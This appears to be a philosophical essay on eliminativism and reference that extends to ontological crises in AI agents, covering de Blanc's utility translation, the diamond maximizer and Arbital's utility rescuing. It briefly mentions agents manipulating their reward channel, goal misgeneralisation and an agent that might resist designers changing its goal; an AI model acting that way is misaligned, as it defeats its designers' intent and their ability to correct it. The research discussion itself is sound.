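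Anna and Ben, by contrast, already accept the same findings about the brain, and they agree that a pattern spread across a network fits three of the everyday claims about belief but not the other two. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with several subscripted words. Let a *belief₁* be any state that fits the first three claims, and a *belief₂* be one that also fits the claim about separate states. Anna and Ben agree that there are beliefs₁ and no beliefs₂. When Anna adds that there are beliefs and Ben denies it, they disagree about whether the word "belief" should mean belief₁ or belief₂.

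Ben could object that he means by "belief" whatever English speakers mean by it, and that Anna has got that meaning wrong. Then they do disagree about a fact, if English is definite enough to settle which of them is right. But the fact is about English, and a linguist could investigate it without studying brains.

The test is harder to apply to people who disagree about meaning itself. Suppose Anna thinks that Clouseau's inner state is *about* the morning train in a way that goes beyond what caused it, what information it carries and what it makes him do. Ben thinks that its being about the train consists only of those things. Forbidding "belief" does not end this disagreement, and forbidding "about" as well may leave them without words to express it. Chalmers's exception covers such cases, but it also means that their silence would not show that they agree.

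The dispute between most eliminativists and their opponents is currently substantive, because they predict different scientific findings. If the findings come in and both sides accept them, the dispute may become verbal, with only the use of a word left to decide.

### Reasons for keeping or dropping a word

Such a decision can still be good or bad. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, discuss scientific terms that turn out to cover several different kinds of thing. Scientists can keep such a term and distinguish the kinds, or drop it and use a separate term for each. Taylor and Vickers argue that the right response depends on the term, the context and the details of the debate, so it may make sense to drop a word in one discussion and keep it in another.

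The word "innate" is a good example. Stich had considerable sympathy with the philosopher Paul Griffiths's view that innateness was a muddled piece of folk biology with no place in serious science. Yet Stich went on organising conferences on the subject and helped to edit three volumes called *The Innate Mind*. A trait may be present at birth, common to a whole species or hard to change by upbringing, and it can have one of these features without the others. Using the word can lead a psychologist who shows that a trait is present at birth to conclude mistakenly that schooling can't change it. That is a reason to avoid the word in a paper on child development, but a midwife can tell parents that sucking is innate without misleading anyone.

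Stich thinks the case for keeping "belief" has grown stronger since the 1980s. In his replies to critics, he points to thriving research full of talk about beliefs, such as work on biases in how people form them, and on how children learn to understand other minds and why autistic children may find this difficult. This puzzled him, because he still thought everyday attributions of belief were as vague as he had argued in 1983.

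Stich takes a possible explanation from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares talk of beliefs to the simplified models used elsewhere in science. A biologist can learn a lot from a model of a predator and its prey without saying exactly which features of a real forest it should match, or how closely. If psychologists use beliefs in this way, vagueness may do little harm and may even help. But Stich warns that psychologists who use the everyday word may have attached it to a different notion without saying so, as Cummins thinks computational psychologists did with "representation". Stich thinks this is unlikely in these fields but wants philosophers to check.

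Chang has argued that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon. Lavoisier's followers had no replacement for its explanation of why metals resemble each other. Chang thinks that if some chemists had kept the concept, they might have made faster progress on the links between chemical reactions, electricity and energy. This can't be tested, but even if he is right, he has shown only that chemists had a reason to keep working with the concept in 1790, which is compatible with phlogiston not existing.

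### Choosing a theory of reference for a purpose

Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, uses reasons of this kind to defend arguments from reference. He develops his earlier suggestion that Churchland could offer an explication, or more exact replacement, of the everyday concept of belief. Carnap set four conditions for a good explication. The new concept should be similar to the old one in relevant respects, precise, fruitful and simple. By fruitful, Carnap meant useful for stating many generalisations, and he treated simplicity as the least important condition.

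Pinder's example is "planet". Before 2006 astronomers had nine standard examples but no agreed definition, and that year the International Astronomical Union adopted one. In Pinder's paraphrase, a planet orbits a star and not another planet, is large enough for its gravity to have made it round but too small for its gravity to start nuclear fusion, and has cleared its orbit of debris. All nine examples qualify except Pluto, which has not cleared its orbit. The new concept is close to the old one but more precise, and Pinder expects it to be more fruitful.

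The defence of arguments from reference rests on two principles. The first is that someone who introduces a new concept may stipulate how it gets its extension, and so which theory of reference is true of it. The second is that if the explication is good, people who work on the subject ought to use the old word for the new concept.

Without the second principle, a critic could accuse Churchland of showing only that nothing satisfies the laws of folk psychology and misrepresenting this as a discovery about beliefs. The accusation fails if psychologists *ought* to use the word "belief" as he does.

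So Pinder has to show that the explication is good. He says the new concept is similar to the old one because it supports the same style of explanation, as when we say that Granny went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and believed there was one there. It is precise because the laws state how to use it, and fruitful because it appears in all of them. If folk psychology may well be radically false, then there may well be no beliefs.

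This argument is awkward for Churchland because the concept is supposed to be fruitful because of the laws it appears in, and he thinks those laws may be radically false. Pinder replies that scientists often call a concept fruitful when the theory around it may turn out to be false, as with the strings of string theory. But he concedes that Churchland has to walk "a fine line".

The reply works as long as it is unsettled whether the theory is true. If physicists came to agree that string theory was radically false, few of them would praise the concept of a string for appearing in the theory's laws. Churchland can therefore use the explication to argue that there *may* be no beliefs, but his reason for adopting it weakens as he comes closer to proving folk psychology false.

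Pinder also considers the objection that a rival explication might pick out something real, and he replies on Churchland's behalf. Churchland holds that nothing comes close to satisfying the everyday laws. So if the rival concept supports explanations of behaviour, they must be quite unlike everyday ones, which makes the rival too dissimilar to the everyday concept. If it supports no explanations of behaviour, it is not fruitful.

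But this assumes that folk psychology is hopeless. The pattern that Anna and Ben discovered supports some everyday explanations, since it combines with desires to cause action and arises when people see things. A concept that picks out this pattern would be fruitful and reasonably similar to the old one. Pinder's defence is therefore strongest where folk psychology is so wrong that most people would agree there are no beliefs anyway.

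Lycan could even copy the strategy. Pinder suggests that Boyd, who defends moral realism, could explicate "good" as whatever property has causally regulated people's use of the word. Lycan could likewise explicate "belief" as whatever inner state has causally regulated our use of that word. If there is one such state and it figures in the laws of psychology, the resulting concept would meet Carnap's conditions at least as well as Churchland's.

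Each side would then choose an explication to suit its purpose, and that purpose may already determine whether the concept counts as eliminated. Someone who wants to know whether anything obeys the laws of folk psychology will prefer Churchland's concept, and someone who wants to know what produces the behaviour we explain by belief will prefer Lycan's. Demanding precision also favours elimination. A referee of Pinder's 2016 paper called the demand "risky", because the more exact a description is, the more likely it is that nothing fits it. Pinder suspects that we should ask only for as much precision as suits our present knowledge.

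One can avoid some of this bias by choosing a purpose that has nothing to do with eliminativism. Stich's early book contains a useful case, based on a real woman he calls Mrs. T, who was born in 1880 and was deeply shocked by President McKinley's assassination in 1901. In old age she lost her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered at once that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die, or what death is. Stich argued that we would no longer say she believes McKinley was assassinated, because the beliefs we attribute to people depend on what else they believe.

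Her carers need a concept that works like this to recognise that she can't draw the obvious conclusions from her own words. A scientist who studies her eyesight needs a different one. On the account of such research that Stich takes from Egan, the content of a visual state depends on what it tracks in the world, so that content would be the same before and after her illness. The carers' and the scientist's purposes favour different concepts, even though neither chose a purpose to win an argument about whether beliefs exist.

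Pinder allows in a footnote that a concept may have more than one good explication. We might then be free to use any of them, or obliged to use the best. In Mrs. T's case, no single explication is best for every purpose. The question of whether there are "beliefs" could then have different answers in a laboratory and a care home, without either answer being arbitrary.

Some purposes also lie outside science. In Pinder's other main example, the philosopher Robin Andreasen explicates "race" in terms of a family tree of human populations that were once fairly isolated from each other. She accepts that most people classify by skin colour and similar features, which they may think predict differences in behaviour or intellect. A reader could accept her whole account of the family tree and still advise biologists to use another word, because people would still associate "race" with those false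 beliefs. Carnap's conditions do not mention such effects, but Stich expected social considerations of this kind to matter.

### Do natural kinds attract reference?

Lewis gave a reason to think that the last step, which all this treats as a decision, is usually a discovery. In papers from the 1980s, he pointed out that our use of a word always fits many candidate referents. Everything anyone has said about water so far fits water, but it equally fits a category that contains water until 2100 and sand after that. "Water" obviously refers to the first. Lewis's explanation is that the first category is more *natural*, because its members really resemble each other and it figures in the laws of nature. On his view, the correct referent is the one that best combines naturalness and fit with our use of the word. Other philosophers called this idea *reference magnetism*, because natural kinds seem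 to attract words.

If this view is right, people who introduce a word may be unable to say what it refers to, and scientists can later find out. The view explains why "oxygen" referred to oxygen when Lavoisier used it, despite his mistake about acids, because the element was by far the most natural thing that came close to fitting his description. It also fits Lycan's view of "belief".

The theory is less helpful with words that may refer to nothing. Electrons are about as natural as anything in physics, so if naturalness can outweigh a poor fit, "phlogiston" may refer to them. It is then hard to see how any term of a discarded theory could fail to refer. A defender can require a minimum degree of fit, but would then need a threshold, and the same need made Lewis's own description theory indefinite about belief.

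He also has to say how much naturalness counts against fit. Suppose, in an invented example, that both come in degrees from 0 to 1, and that a candidate's score is

w × fit + (1 − w) × naturalness,

where w is the weight of fit. The pattern in the brain fits 0.65 of what people say about belief but is rather a jumble, with a naturalness of 0.30. A simpler kind of state, which humans share with mice, fits only 0.40 but has a naturalness of 0.80.

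| Weight of fit (w) | Score of the pattern | Score of the simpler state | "Belief" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.48 | The pattern |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.60 | The simpler state |

If a candidate must also score at least 0.65, "belief" refers to nothing on either line. No discovery about brains or mice would show which weight or minimum is correct. Other words might provide evidence, but "water" and "oxygen" are little help in choosing a weight, because the natural candidate scores highest at almost any weight.

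Besides, not every word is meant to name a natural kind. People call something a table because of how they use it, and tables have no common inner nature for scientists to find. In *Eliminativism as Magic*, Jacobson complains that Stich's 1996 argument depends on treating beliefs as natural kinds. If "belief" is more like "table" than like "water", failing to find such a kind would not show that there are no beliefs, nor would discovering a related natural kind show that the word had referred to it all along.

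Lewis would also have to answer the objection that Bishop and Stich raise against every substantive account of reference. But naturalness can matter even if it does not determine reference. Whether a kind is natural does not depend on us, and words for natural kinds are useful because what scientists learn about some members will usually hold for the rest. If psychologists found a single natural kind of state that fitted most of what people say about belief, it would be perverse to say that there are no beliefs, much as it would have been perverse to say that there are no stars. If they find several such kinds, or none, they cannot use naturalness to decide whether to say that there are beliefs.

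## How an artificial agent's goals can lose their objects

Psychologists can run experiments without settling whether beliefs exist. A machine whose goal refers to an object from a discarded theory may not be able to leave such a question open, because it has to compare the possible results of its actions before it can choose one. Its *world-model*, which AI writers often call its ontology, is the set of states and laws it uses to represent the world. Its *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state a number, which the agent tries to make large. If its designers wrote the rule for the states of one world-model and the agent then adopts another, the rule no longer applies to any state the agent considers. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*.

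In his example, designers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model and may not appear in it at all, so the agent can't use their movement to work out how good a state is.

De Blanc had discussed these ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009. Writers on the forum LessWrong took up the term, and the forum's *Ontological Crisis* lists posts on the subject up to November 2025. *Ontological Crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and has to rethink what to aim for.

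Designers can avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its world-model changes. For example, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change something in the world. The reward is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may learn to manipulate the reward.

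### Translating a utility function between two models

De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. He works this out for *finite state models*, which have a limited number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probabilities of the new state depend on the action and the previous state, and the probabilities of the reading depend only on the new state.

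1. Write each model as a set of matrices. For each action x there is a matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each present state. One more matrix, A, gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The old model has the matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must have the same actions and readings.
2. Introduce a map φ from new states to old ones. It need not match each new state with a single old state, and may say, for example, that a new state corresponds to either of two old states with equal probability. Introduce a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes this as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.
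3. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The translated states should also give the right sensor readings.
4. Measure the errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two probability distributions p and q, this is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The maps should minimise

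Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

5. Give each new state y the average utility of the old states to which φ maps it:

U′(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) U(x), where x now runs over the old states.

The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula has an extra factor in each term that makes the matrix dimensions incompatible.

He gives three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should match them almost exactly. He defends the last requirement by saying that both models represent the same reality, so we can expect both to resemble it and therefore each other. This argument is reasonable for a small correction, but much less convincing when the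 agent has changed its model because the old one was badly wrong.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several maps that no small change would improve. The table shows the best result of ten runs, rounded to two decimal places. The last two rows show the translated utilities for his goal and for a different goal, which is to stand on the second square from the left.

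| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

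The agent should still go to the right end, which de Blanc says agrees with our intuitions. This case is easy because the agent can identify the right end in both models. With the other goal, the new middle square gets half the utility of the second square. The designers might have wanted the second square from the left or a place one third of the way along, and the structure of the two corridors doesn't show which they wanted.

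De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to extend it to continuous models, to models with time steps of different lengths, and to agents whose sensors or motors change. He also gives no independent reason why an agent ought to value whatever the best structural match picks out. He tests the result against intuition, much as philosophers test theories of reference.

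The method is also biased toward retaining the old objects. Suppose an agent's goal was to fill a vessel with phlogiston, and its old model includes a reachable state in which the vessel is full. If φ matches no new state to that old one, even in part, the third term in the sum is infinite. Any map with a finite score must therefore match some new state, at least partly, to the vessel full of phlogiston. The agent would get a substitute goal, and could not conclude that there was never any phlogiston to collect.

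### Two equally good maps

Even where a substitute is acceptable, the method may allow more than one. In an invented example, a robot's goal is to keep a door closed. Its old model has two states, open (utility 0) and closed (utility 1). Its light sensor reads "bright" with probability 0.8 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The new model adds a third state, ajar, in which the sensor reads "bright" with probability 0.5. For simplicity, the robot can only wait, and the door does not move.

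One map counts "ajar" as "open". Its reverse takes "closed" to "closed", and "open" to either "open" or "ajar" with equal probability. The other map counts "ajar" as "closed", and its reverse splits "closed" between "closed" and "ajar" in the same way.

| Part of the score | "Ajar" counts as open | "Ajar" counts as closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the new model's states from the old | 1.386 | 1.386 |
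| Predicting the new model's readings from the old | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Predicting the old model's states from the new | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting the old model's readings from the new | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| **Total** | **1.66** | **1.66** |
| **Utility of open, ajar and closed** | **0, 0, 1** | **0, 1, 1** |

The largest entry comes from translating a state into the old model and back. With the first map, an open door and an ajar door each come back as open or ajar with equal probability. In both cases the error is ln 2, or about 0.693. The second map produces the same errors for closed and ajar doors.

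The two maps have equal scores but give the robot different goals. With the first map, the robot would prefer an even chance of an open or a closed door, worth 0.5, to a door that is certainly ajar, worth 0. With the second, it would prefer the ajar door, worth 1.

A compromise map that counts "ajar" as half open and half closed would give it a utility of 0.5. This map predicts the new sensor readings perfectly. But it scores 2.26 even if "open" and "closed" are each translated back to "ajar" a quarter of the time, because translating the door's state into the old model and back is less likely to return the original state. Either extreme therefore does better than the compromise under de Blanc's criterion. A program that improves random maps in small steps could settle on either extreme, depending on where it started. The robot already knows both models completely, so studying the door further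 wouldn't help. It would help to know why the designers wanted the door closed. If they wanted to keep the cat in, "ajar" should count as open.

### An agent that makes diamonds

A designer might hope to prevent such ambiguity by defining the goal precisely. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem of describing a program that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as physically possible. He measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. He chose a simple goal to show that the complexity of human values isn't the only reason it is hard to give an AI system the right goal. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted in a comment that this problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

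Yudkowsky published the puzzle on Arbital, whose article *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents every carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bonded to it. Its utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The question is what happens when the agent encounters evidence for nuclear and quantum physics.

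If the programmers have allowed the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms, it never has a crisis, because its utility function applies to every hypothesis it can consider. But it still has to explain the evidence for quantum physics. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, exactly as it would if it valued only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. Keeping the old world-model preserves the goal as written, but the goal no longer has anything to do with the diamonds around us.

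The commonsense response is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to rewrite the utility function accordingly. Arbital calls this task *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. Even this rewriting requires a decision about value, because carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the agent must decide whether diamonds made of it count. Yudkowsky's definition settles the question in advance by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write it only because he already knew about neutrons.

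Two of the suggested ways to find diamonds in an unfamiliar world-model closely resemble theories of reference. One is to search the new model for whatever fits a description, such as things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. The other is to label pictures of diamonds and tell the agent to look for whatever caused them. The second method faces the qua problem, since a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the camera and the lamp. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about ambiguous cases, but adds that it may then have to find the programmers in its new model. The same difficulty arises if the agent had learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields.

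One commenter on the proposal thinks the problem arises only because the definition of diamond is written by hand. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could still use that ability to recognise programmers after it changed its theory of physics. Its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its other beliefs. This is a strong objection to treating the diamond puzzle as a realistic design problem, since people rarely lose track of diamonds when they study quantum mechanics. It is less convincing for unclear cases, because an agent that learns to recognise diamonds from ordinary examples may not learn whether to count diamonds made of carbon-14.

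### Giving up a goal or rescuing it

The agent may also fail to find any translation. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function receives the wrong type of input and the robot's program crashes.

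Wei Dai suggests that people are in a similar position. In our everyday model, the self, other people and matter are basic, and pain is something a person simply has. Physics has no such categories. He thinks people avoid the crash because they keep the everyday model for their values and use physics only in limited situations to make better predictions. But he doubts this will still work if people can copy themselves or merge their minds.

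He also thinks there may be no solution. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, so they will accept a translation of their values only if some principle supports it. Evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal, so there may be no such principle. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions, since many translations would preserve the robot's ordinary behaviour and it is difficult to choose among them. The same difficulty arises for the robot with the door.

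Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no heat, only moving particles, or they could conclude that the particles' motion *is* heat and go on valuing it. The article argues for the second response and proposes that if X turns out to be composed of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

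The proposal is explicitly about what people should value. A person who no longer values warmth and a person who values the particles' motion can both be consistent, so a confused person can't choose between these outcomes just by wanting to be consistent. Arbital appeals instead to our intuition that it would be foolish to end up valuing nothing.

This is a good reply to despair, but the rule applies only where X has turned out to be composed of something. With heat, physicists already agree that the old object exists and that people had misdescribed it. Theories of reference disagree about whether beliefs or phlogiston turned out to be composed of anything, so the rule can't answer that question.

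Arbital considers people who had come to think that what they valued was the fluid caloric. They can "rewind" to the feeling of warmth they had before they learned the false theory and attach that feeling to the motion of particles. They need not look for the thing most like caloric, which might be electricity. An artificial agent may be unable to rewind. If its designers gave it only a utility function over amounts of caloric, it has no earlier feeling to return to. The designers can rewind on its behalf, since they know why they wanted caloric, but only if the agent lets them change its goal.

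### Has a trained system had an ontological crisis?

Nobody appears to have shown a trained AI system going through such a crisis. In recent work, researchers have usually avoided it by keeping some signal of success fixed while the rest of the agent's model of the world changes.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes the closest example, a system that revises both its list of objects and its idea of the goal. The system was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a program that specifies which objects are on the screen, how they behave and what earns a reward. When a prediction fails, the system rewrites the program and may add distinctions between objects. It completed 20 of the 25 public games and raised the model's score for efficiency relative to human players from 1.5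 to 78.4 per cent.

This does change the system's world-model and, with it, how the system states its goal. But the goal does not lose its object in de Blanc's sense. Courtis and colleagues require each new program to predict every reward the system has already received. The system is trying to find out what the game rewards, so a wrong guess about the goal is just another false hypothesis.

*Reward as Observation* (2026) relies on the reward even more directly. Its driving agent sees only its past actions and rewards, so it can move from a two-dimensional racing game to a three-dimensional one without further training. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a mathematical account of agents that revise their beliefs about causes. It treats utility as one of the variables in the model and suggests assuming that the agent can always observe it. De Blanc's objection to AIXI also applies to these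 designs. They keep the reward fixed, but it may no longer track what the designers wanted.

Other methods would leave a goal more vulnerable to losing its objects. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes agents that first learn to predict the results of actions and only later learn which results are valuable. One technique, *successor features*, lets an agent quickly evaluate what it has learned for any reward that is a weighted sum of certain features of the world. If a new world-model replaced those features, the old weights would have nothing to multiply. One could try to prevent this by keeping some concepts in place. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) does so by forcing one layer of the world-model to represent concepts that people can interpret, though its aim is to preserve the agent's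 useful knowledge rather than its goal. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee the terms of an old theory have counterparts in a new one.

A crisis would be hard to recognise from behaviour alone. A trained agent may keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes this from failures in which the agent acts at random or not at all. But an agent can pursue the wrong goal without having changed its world-model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also points out that some utility function and world-model may fit even an agent that acts purely at random, so a fitted utility function doesn't show what the agent has learned.

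A convincing experiment would have to examine the agent's internal workings. Researchers could train one part of a system to score the states of a learned world-model, then replace that world-model with a better one trained separately and give no further rewards. If the scoring part still worked, they could see which new states it scored highest. If it failed, the system would be in the same position as Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot, and the researchers would have to decide how to connect the old scores to the new states.

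## Whether the outcome of an agent's ontological crisis is a fact or a choice

The theories of reference that philosophers apply to "phlogiston" and "belief" can also serve as rules for connecting an agent's old goal to its new world-model. Different rules can make the same agent act differently. Whether one of the rules is correct depends on what we want to know about the agent.

### An agent that collects dephlogisticated air

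In an invented example, designers who believe in phlogiston build an agent to run a small laboratory. Its utility function gives one point for each litre of "dephlogisticated air" in a tank at the end of the day. The agent then learns modern chemistry and becomes certain it is true. It can now heat either of two materials.

- Heating the red calx of mercury puts 10 litres of oxygen in the tank.
- Heating chalk puts 30 litres of carbon dioxide in the tank.

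Yesterday the agent would have heated the calx, because in the old chemistry only the calx gives dephlogisticated air. Its action today depends on the rule in its program.

A *description rule* counts whatever fits the designers' description, "air that has lost its phlogiston". A *causal rule* counts the kind of gas the designers first applied the phrase to, which was oxygen. Under a rule based on Kitcher's theory, what counts depends on whether the designers set the goal by typing in the description or by showing the agent a jar of the gas and telling it to collect more.

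| Rule | Points for heating the calx | Points for heating the chalk | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description rule | 0 | 0 | It is indifferent |
| Causal rule | 10 | 0 | It heats the calx |
| Kitcher's rule, if the designers typed in the description | 0 | 0 | It is indifferent |
| Kitcher's rule, if the designers showed it a jar | 10 | 0 | It heats the calx |

The agent is indifferent only if it is certain that the old chemistry is false. If it still gave the old chemistry a 1 per cent chance of being true, the description rule would give the calx an expected score of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the chalk 0. The agent would then heat the calx only because of a possibility it considers very unlikely.

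The wording of a description can matter as much as the choice between theories of reference. "Air without phlogiston" might mean air that has lost its phlogiston or air that contains none. According to modern chemistry, no gas contains phlogiston, so every gas fits the second reading. With that reading, the agent would score 10 for the calx and 30 for the chalk, and fill its tank with carbon dioxide.

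Kitcher's rule should be easier to apply to this agent than to Priestley, because engineers can keep a record of how they set a goal. *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* (Thorsteinsson 2017) discusses a "retrospection problem" for Kitcher's account, which is that later interpreters, not the historical speakers, select the beliefs that fix a term's reference. Designers could avoid this by stating at the start whether the jar or the description takes priority. But designers who thought the two always went together would have had no reason to do so. If they supplied both, a later reader of the record has to select one.

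### What the agent will do, what it meant and what it should do

What the agent *will do* is a fact about its design. If its program contains the causal rule, it will heat the calx, whatever philosophers conclude about reference. If its program contains no rule, it may crash like Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot. In a trained system, the rule may be one that nobody wrote or intended.

What the agent's goal *referred to* is the kind of question Stich discusses. Here, the question is whether "dephlogisticated air", as the designers used the term, referred to oxygen or to nothing.

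What the agent *ought to do* depends on why the people who built it or use it wanted the gas. If they wanted it to help patients breathe, the agent ought to heat the calx, and a tank of carbon dioxide could kill someone. If they wanted to test the phlogiston theory, the agent ought to report that there is no such thing as air that has lost its phlogiston, and stop.

The answers can differ. An agent with the description rule might toss a coin and heat the chalk, even though its goal had always referred to oxygen, which the patients needed.

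Stich's indeterminacy argument concerns only what the goal referred to. If it succeeds, there may be no fact about whether "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen. The agent will still act in some way, and the patients will still need oxygen.

His argument about REFERENCE\* and its rivals also applies to a designer who says that the agent ought to stop work because its goal turned out to refer to nothing. If ordinary reference is special only because our intuitions favour it, the designer has not yet given a reason to stop. The argument does not affect the reason about the patients, since that reason does not involve reference.

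Stich made these arguments about predicates such as "believes that it is raining", not about the goals of machines. The writers on ontological crises did not draw on him. De Blanc's only reference is to a paper by Hutter, and *Natural Latents*, which is about translating between world-models, takes its problem of indeterminacy from Quine. Applying Stich's arguments to an agent's crisis is therefore an inference that none of these writers makes.

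### Does a goal need a rule of reference?

Bishop and Stich object to arguments that go from a theory of reference to a claim about what exists. The designers of the laboratory agent can avoid such arguments. They can rewrite the program to give one point for each litre of oxygen without saying that dephlogisticated air exists or ever existed. The agent needs only a *scoring rule*, which gives a number to each state of the new world-model that it has to compare. The designers could base this rule on a causal theory of reference, but they could also start from what the patients need.

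A scoring rule commits its designers to much less than a theory of reference would. One might object that every such rule is itself a theory of reference, since an agent that gets points for oxygen behaves exactly as if "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen. But the rule covers only one phrase in one program. It does not have to give sensible results for "Jonah" or "Venus", and it does not imply that Priestley spoke truly. If philosophers later proved that the phrase had referred to nothing, the designers would have no reason to change the program.

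They would lose this freedom if they defended the rule by saying that the goal had *really meant* oxygen, because that is a claim about reference, and they would need the same evidence for it as anyone else.

A scoring rule also doesn't have to settle every case. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth points out that an agent can maximise its utility without working out the total. It only has to know how its utility changes with the things its actions affect. Of the laboratory agent's two actions, the causal rule scores heating the calx higher, and the description rule scores them equally. If these are the only candidate rules, the agent can heat the calx without deciding which rule is right.

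The agent does have to weigh the rules against each other if it also takes seriously the reading on which every gas counts. Let p be its weight on the causal rule and q its weight on that reading. Any remaining weight can go to the description rule, because that rule adds nothing to either score.

- Heating the calx scores 10p + 10q, since oxygen counts on both the causal rule and the "every gas" reading.
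- Heating the chalk scores 30q.

The agent heats the calx if 10p + 10q > 30q, which means p > 2q. So a rule on which the old term is empty doesn't affect this choice, whatever its weight, unless the agent has something else to gain. For example, if the agent loses one more point in fuel by heating the calx than by heating the chalk, and q is zero, it heats the calx only if p is more than 0.1.

The numbers p and q can be the probabilities that each rule is correct only if there is a fact about what the phrase referred to. If there is no such fact, none of the rules is correct in that sense. The numbers could still express how much the designers care about each possible result, but then someone has to choose them.

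### When a new theory must contain the old variable

Sometimes the outcome is mostly a matter of fact. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell start from Quine's observation that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They ask when a variable in one model must still have a counterpart in the other.

Their subject is *latent variables*, which an agent infers instead of observing directly. In the laboratory example, the agent can't see which gas is in its tank, so it fills two jars from the tank and puts a burning candle in one and a mouse in the other. Let X₁ be how well the candle burns, X₂ how long the mouse lives, and Λ the old model's variable for the gas in the tank, whose value is either dephlogisticated air or ordinary air. The theorem involves three conditions.

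1. *Agreement.* The old and new models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
2. *Mediation.* Once one knows the latent variable, the candle gives no further information about the mouse:

 P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The new model's latent variable has to meet this condition too.
3. *Redundancy.* Either jar alone is enough to work out Λ. If the candle burns brightly or the mouse lives a long time, the tank contains dephlogisticated air.

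A latent variable that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both models meet the first two conditions, the old variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new one if and only if the old variable is a natural latent.

In the new model, the candle and the mouse are related only through the new latent variable. Both reveal Λ, so they share the information about Λ, and the new variable must contain it. For the converse, suppose that the new model uses the candle's behaviour itself as its latent variable. This meets the mediation condition, because someone who already knows how the candle burned has nothing more to learn about it. If Λ is to be a function of every permitted new variable, it must be a function of this one, so the candle alone must reveal it. The same argument applies to the mouse, and together these two requirements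 are the redundancy condition.

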